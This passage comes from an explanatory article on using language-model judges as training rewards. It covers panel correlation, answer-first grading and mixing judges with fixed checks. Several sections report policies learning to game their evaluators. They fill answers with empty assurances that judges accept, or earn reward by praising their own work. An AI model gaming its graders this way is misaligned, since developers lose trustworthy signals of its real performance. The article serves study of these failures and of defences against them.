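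In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) averaged the judges instead of requiring all of them to agree. They trained Qwen3 4B on school mathematics. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with the official answers. The model could reason, unlike in Zhou's main runs.

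When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The answers filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the policy's verdict with those of three other models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy had learned phrases that most of the evaluators accepted. A developer who can measure accuracy could stop training before the collapse, but would have no such measure to show when to stop on essays or advice.

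#### Why the judges fail together

Zhou's explanation is that judges without an answer key all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and q_i(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. If every q_i rises with s, and the judges otherwise err independently, then

share accepted by all judges = average of q_1(s) · q_2(s) · q_3(s) ≥ FPR_1 · FPR_2 · FPR_3

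where FPR_i is judge i's overall false-positive rate. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge has a false-positive rate of 50%, so three unrelated judges would all accept 12.5% of the wrong answers. These three accept 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, they accept 73%.

Zhou proves that a panel's acceptance rate approaches 100% wherever every judge's does, as long as an extra "accept" never counts against an answer. Majority votes and averages with a cutoff both meet this condition.

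The proof assumes that every judge responds to the same single quality and will accept any answer with enough of it. It would not hold for a strict panel if one judge kept rejecting a certain kind of mistake, for instance because it runs the code. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the answers that every judge accepts.

Zhou's measurements suggest that the judges tend to accept the same wrong answers, but that most of the panel's failure came from the judges' individual false-positive rates. In the run with detailed figures, the strict panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers after self-play. Independent judges with the same false-positive rates would have accepted 47%, so correlation added only eight percentage points.

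### Answering before grading

In Zhou's experiments, the remedy that worked was making the judge write its own answer first. When the judge was only told to solve the problem and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down an answer before comparing, and accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. This test used 128 questions, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one wrong answer.

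In a larger test of 1,319 questions, the judge solved each problem with the policy's answer completely hidden. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. The method also worked for a Llama judge, whose discrimination rose from 0.08 to 0.91 when it committed to an answer before grading.

The judge's own error rate limits how many wrong answers it can accept:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy at solving the problems

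A judge that accepts only answers matching its own will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Zhou's judge solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate could be at most 7%. Under the ordinary instruction the rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, and Zhou takes this as proof that the judge was adapting its supposed solution to the answer it was grading.

Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the reward for self-play. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The remedy prevented the scores from inflating, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat. It also kept false positives at about 0.5% in three runs with a Gemma policy, where Qwen3 4B solved the problems.

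In these runs, the judge had an advantage that it would lack in an ordinary self-rewarding loop. It solved 93% of the problems, while the policy, which had to answer without reasoning, solved about 20% of the same test set. If both solved 30%, the limit on false positives would be 70%, which is too high to be much of a safeguard. The judge would also tend to repeat the policy's mistakes, because they are the same model. Its reward would then mostly measure agreement with the model's usual answer, and He and colleagues found that rewarding such agreement can reinforce wrong answers as easily as right ones.

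A test with weak judges shows the problem. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding tasks, and a judge picked the one it liked best. No training took place. Zhou measured how far the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs exceeded the share that passed the real software tests:

| Judge | Ordinary grading | After committing to its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
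| Qwen3 8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |

The small judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, so its verdicts got worse when it compared programs with them. Even for the 8-billion-parameter judge, more than half of the gap remained. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge can't rely on an exact match as it can with a numerical answer.

That requirement rules out much of the work developers use self-grading for. For the tenant's question, a judge could first write down the legal deadline and reject every answer that gives another date. It could not do the same for the tone of a letter or the order of the advice. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric in such cases, but has not tested this. When Mahbub and Feng made two answers alike in style, judges chose the one they agreed with. Answering first can't remove that bias either, because it makes agreement with the judge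 the grading rule, which helps only if the judge is usually right.

### Mixing a judge with fixed checks

When only some tasks have a checkable answer, a developer can combine the judge's scores with automatic checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* does this at a ratio of nine to one, after its policy learned to earn points by praising its own work. It multiplies the judge's average score by five, which gives a reward between 5 and 25. A check gives 25 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

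If the ratio sets the weights for a single answer, failing a check lowers the reward by 2.5 points, and an undeserved one-point rise in the judge's average score raises it by 4.5. Self-praise that caused an answer to fail its check would therefore still increase the reward if it raised the judge's average by more than about 0.56 points. The Qwen Team reports that training with the combined reward was stable, but the team made several other changes to stop self-praise at the same time. The reward section gives no comparison with the judge alone, so the contribution of the checks is unknown.

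Rentschler and Roberts tested this more directly by showing the evaluator the official answer on 10% of the training prompts. Accuracy then stayed stable through long training, which had ended in collapse without those answers. When the evaluator saw official answers on only 1% of prompts, accuracy declined slightly.

The reward is the log of the probability that the evaluator says "Yes", which may explain why so few checks were enough. A probability of 90% gives a reward of about −0.1, while an evaluator that detects a wrong answer might give "Yes" a probability of 0.1%, for a reward of −6.9. A rare check can therefore lower the policy's reward far more than fooling the evaluator elsewhere raises it. The same checks would have much less weight under a pass/fail reward or in standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation.

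Both methods spread their checks over the data without regard to risk. *JuryProbe* (2026) instead looks for the cases where a panel's agreement is least trustworthy and checks the "accept" verdicts on those against evidence. *AgentTune* more crudely caps the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents it should rely on. A policy could satisfy this rule by copying a single word, so the rule catches only the most obvious fabrications.
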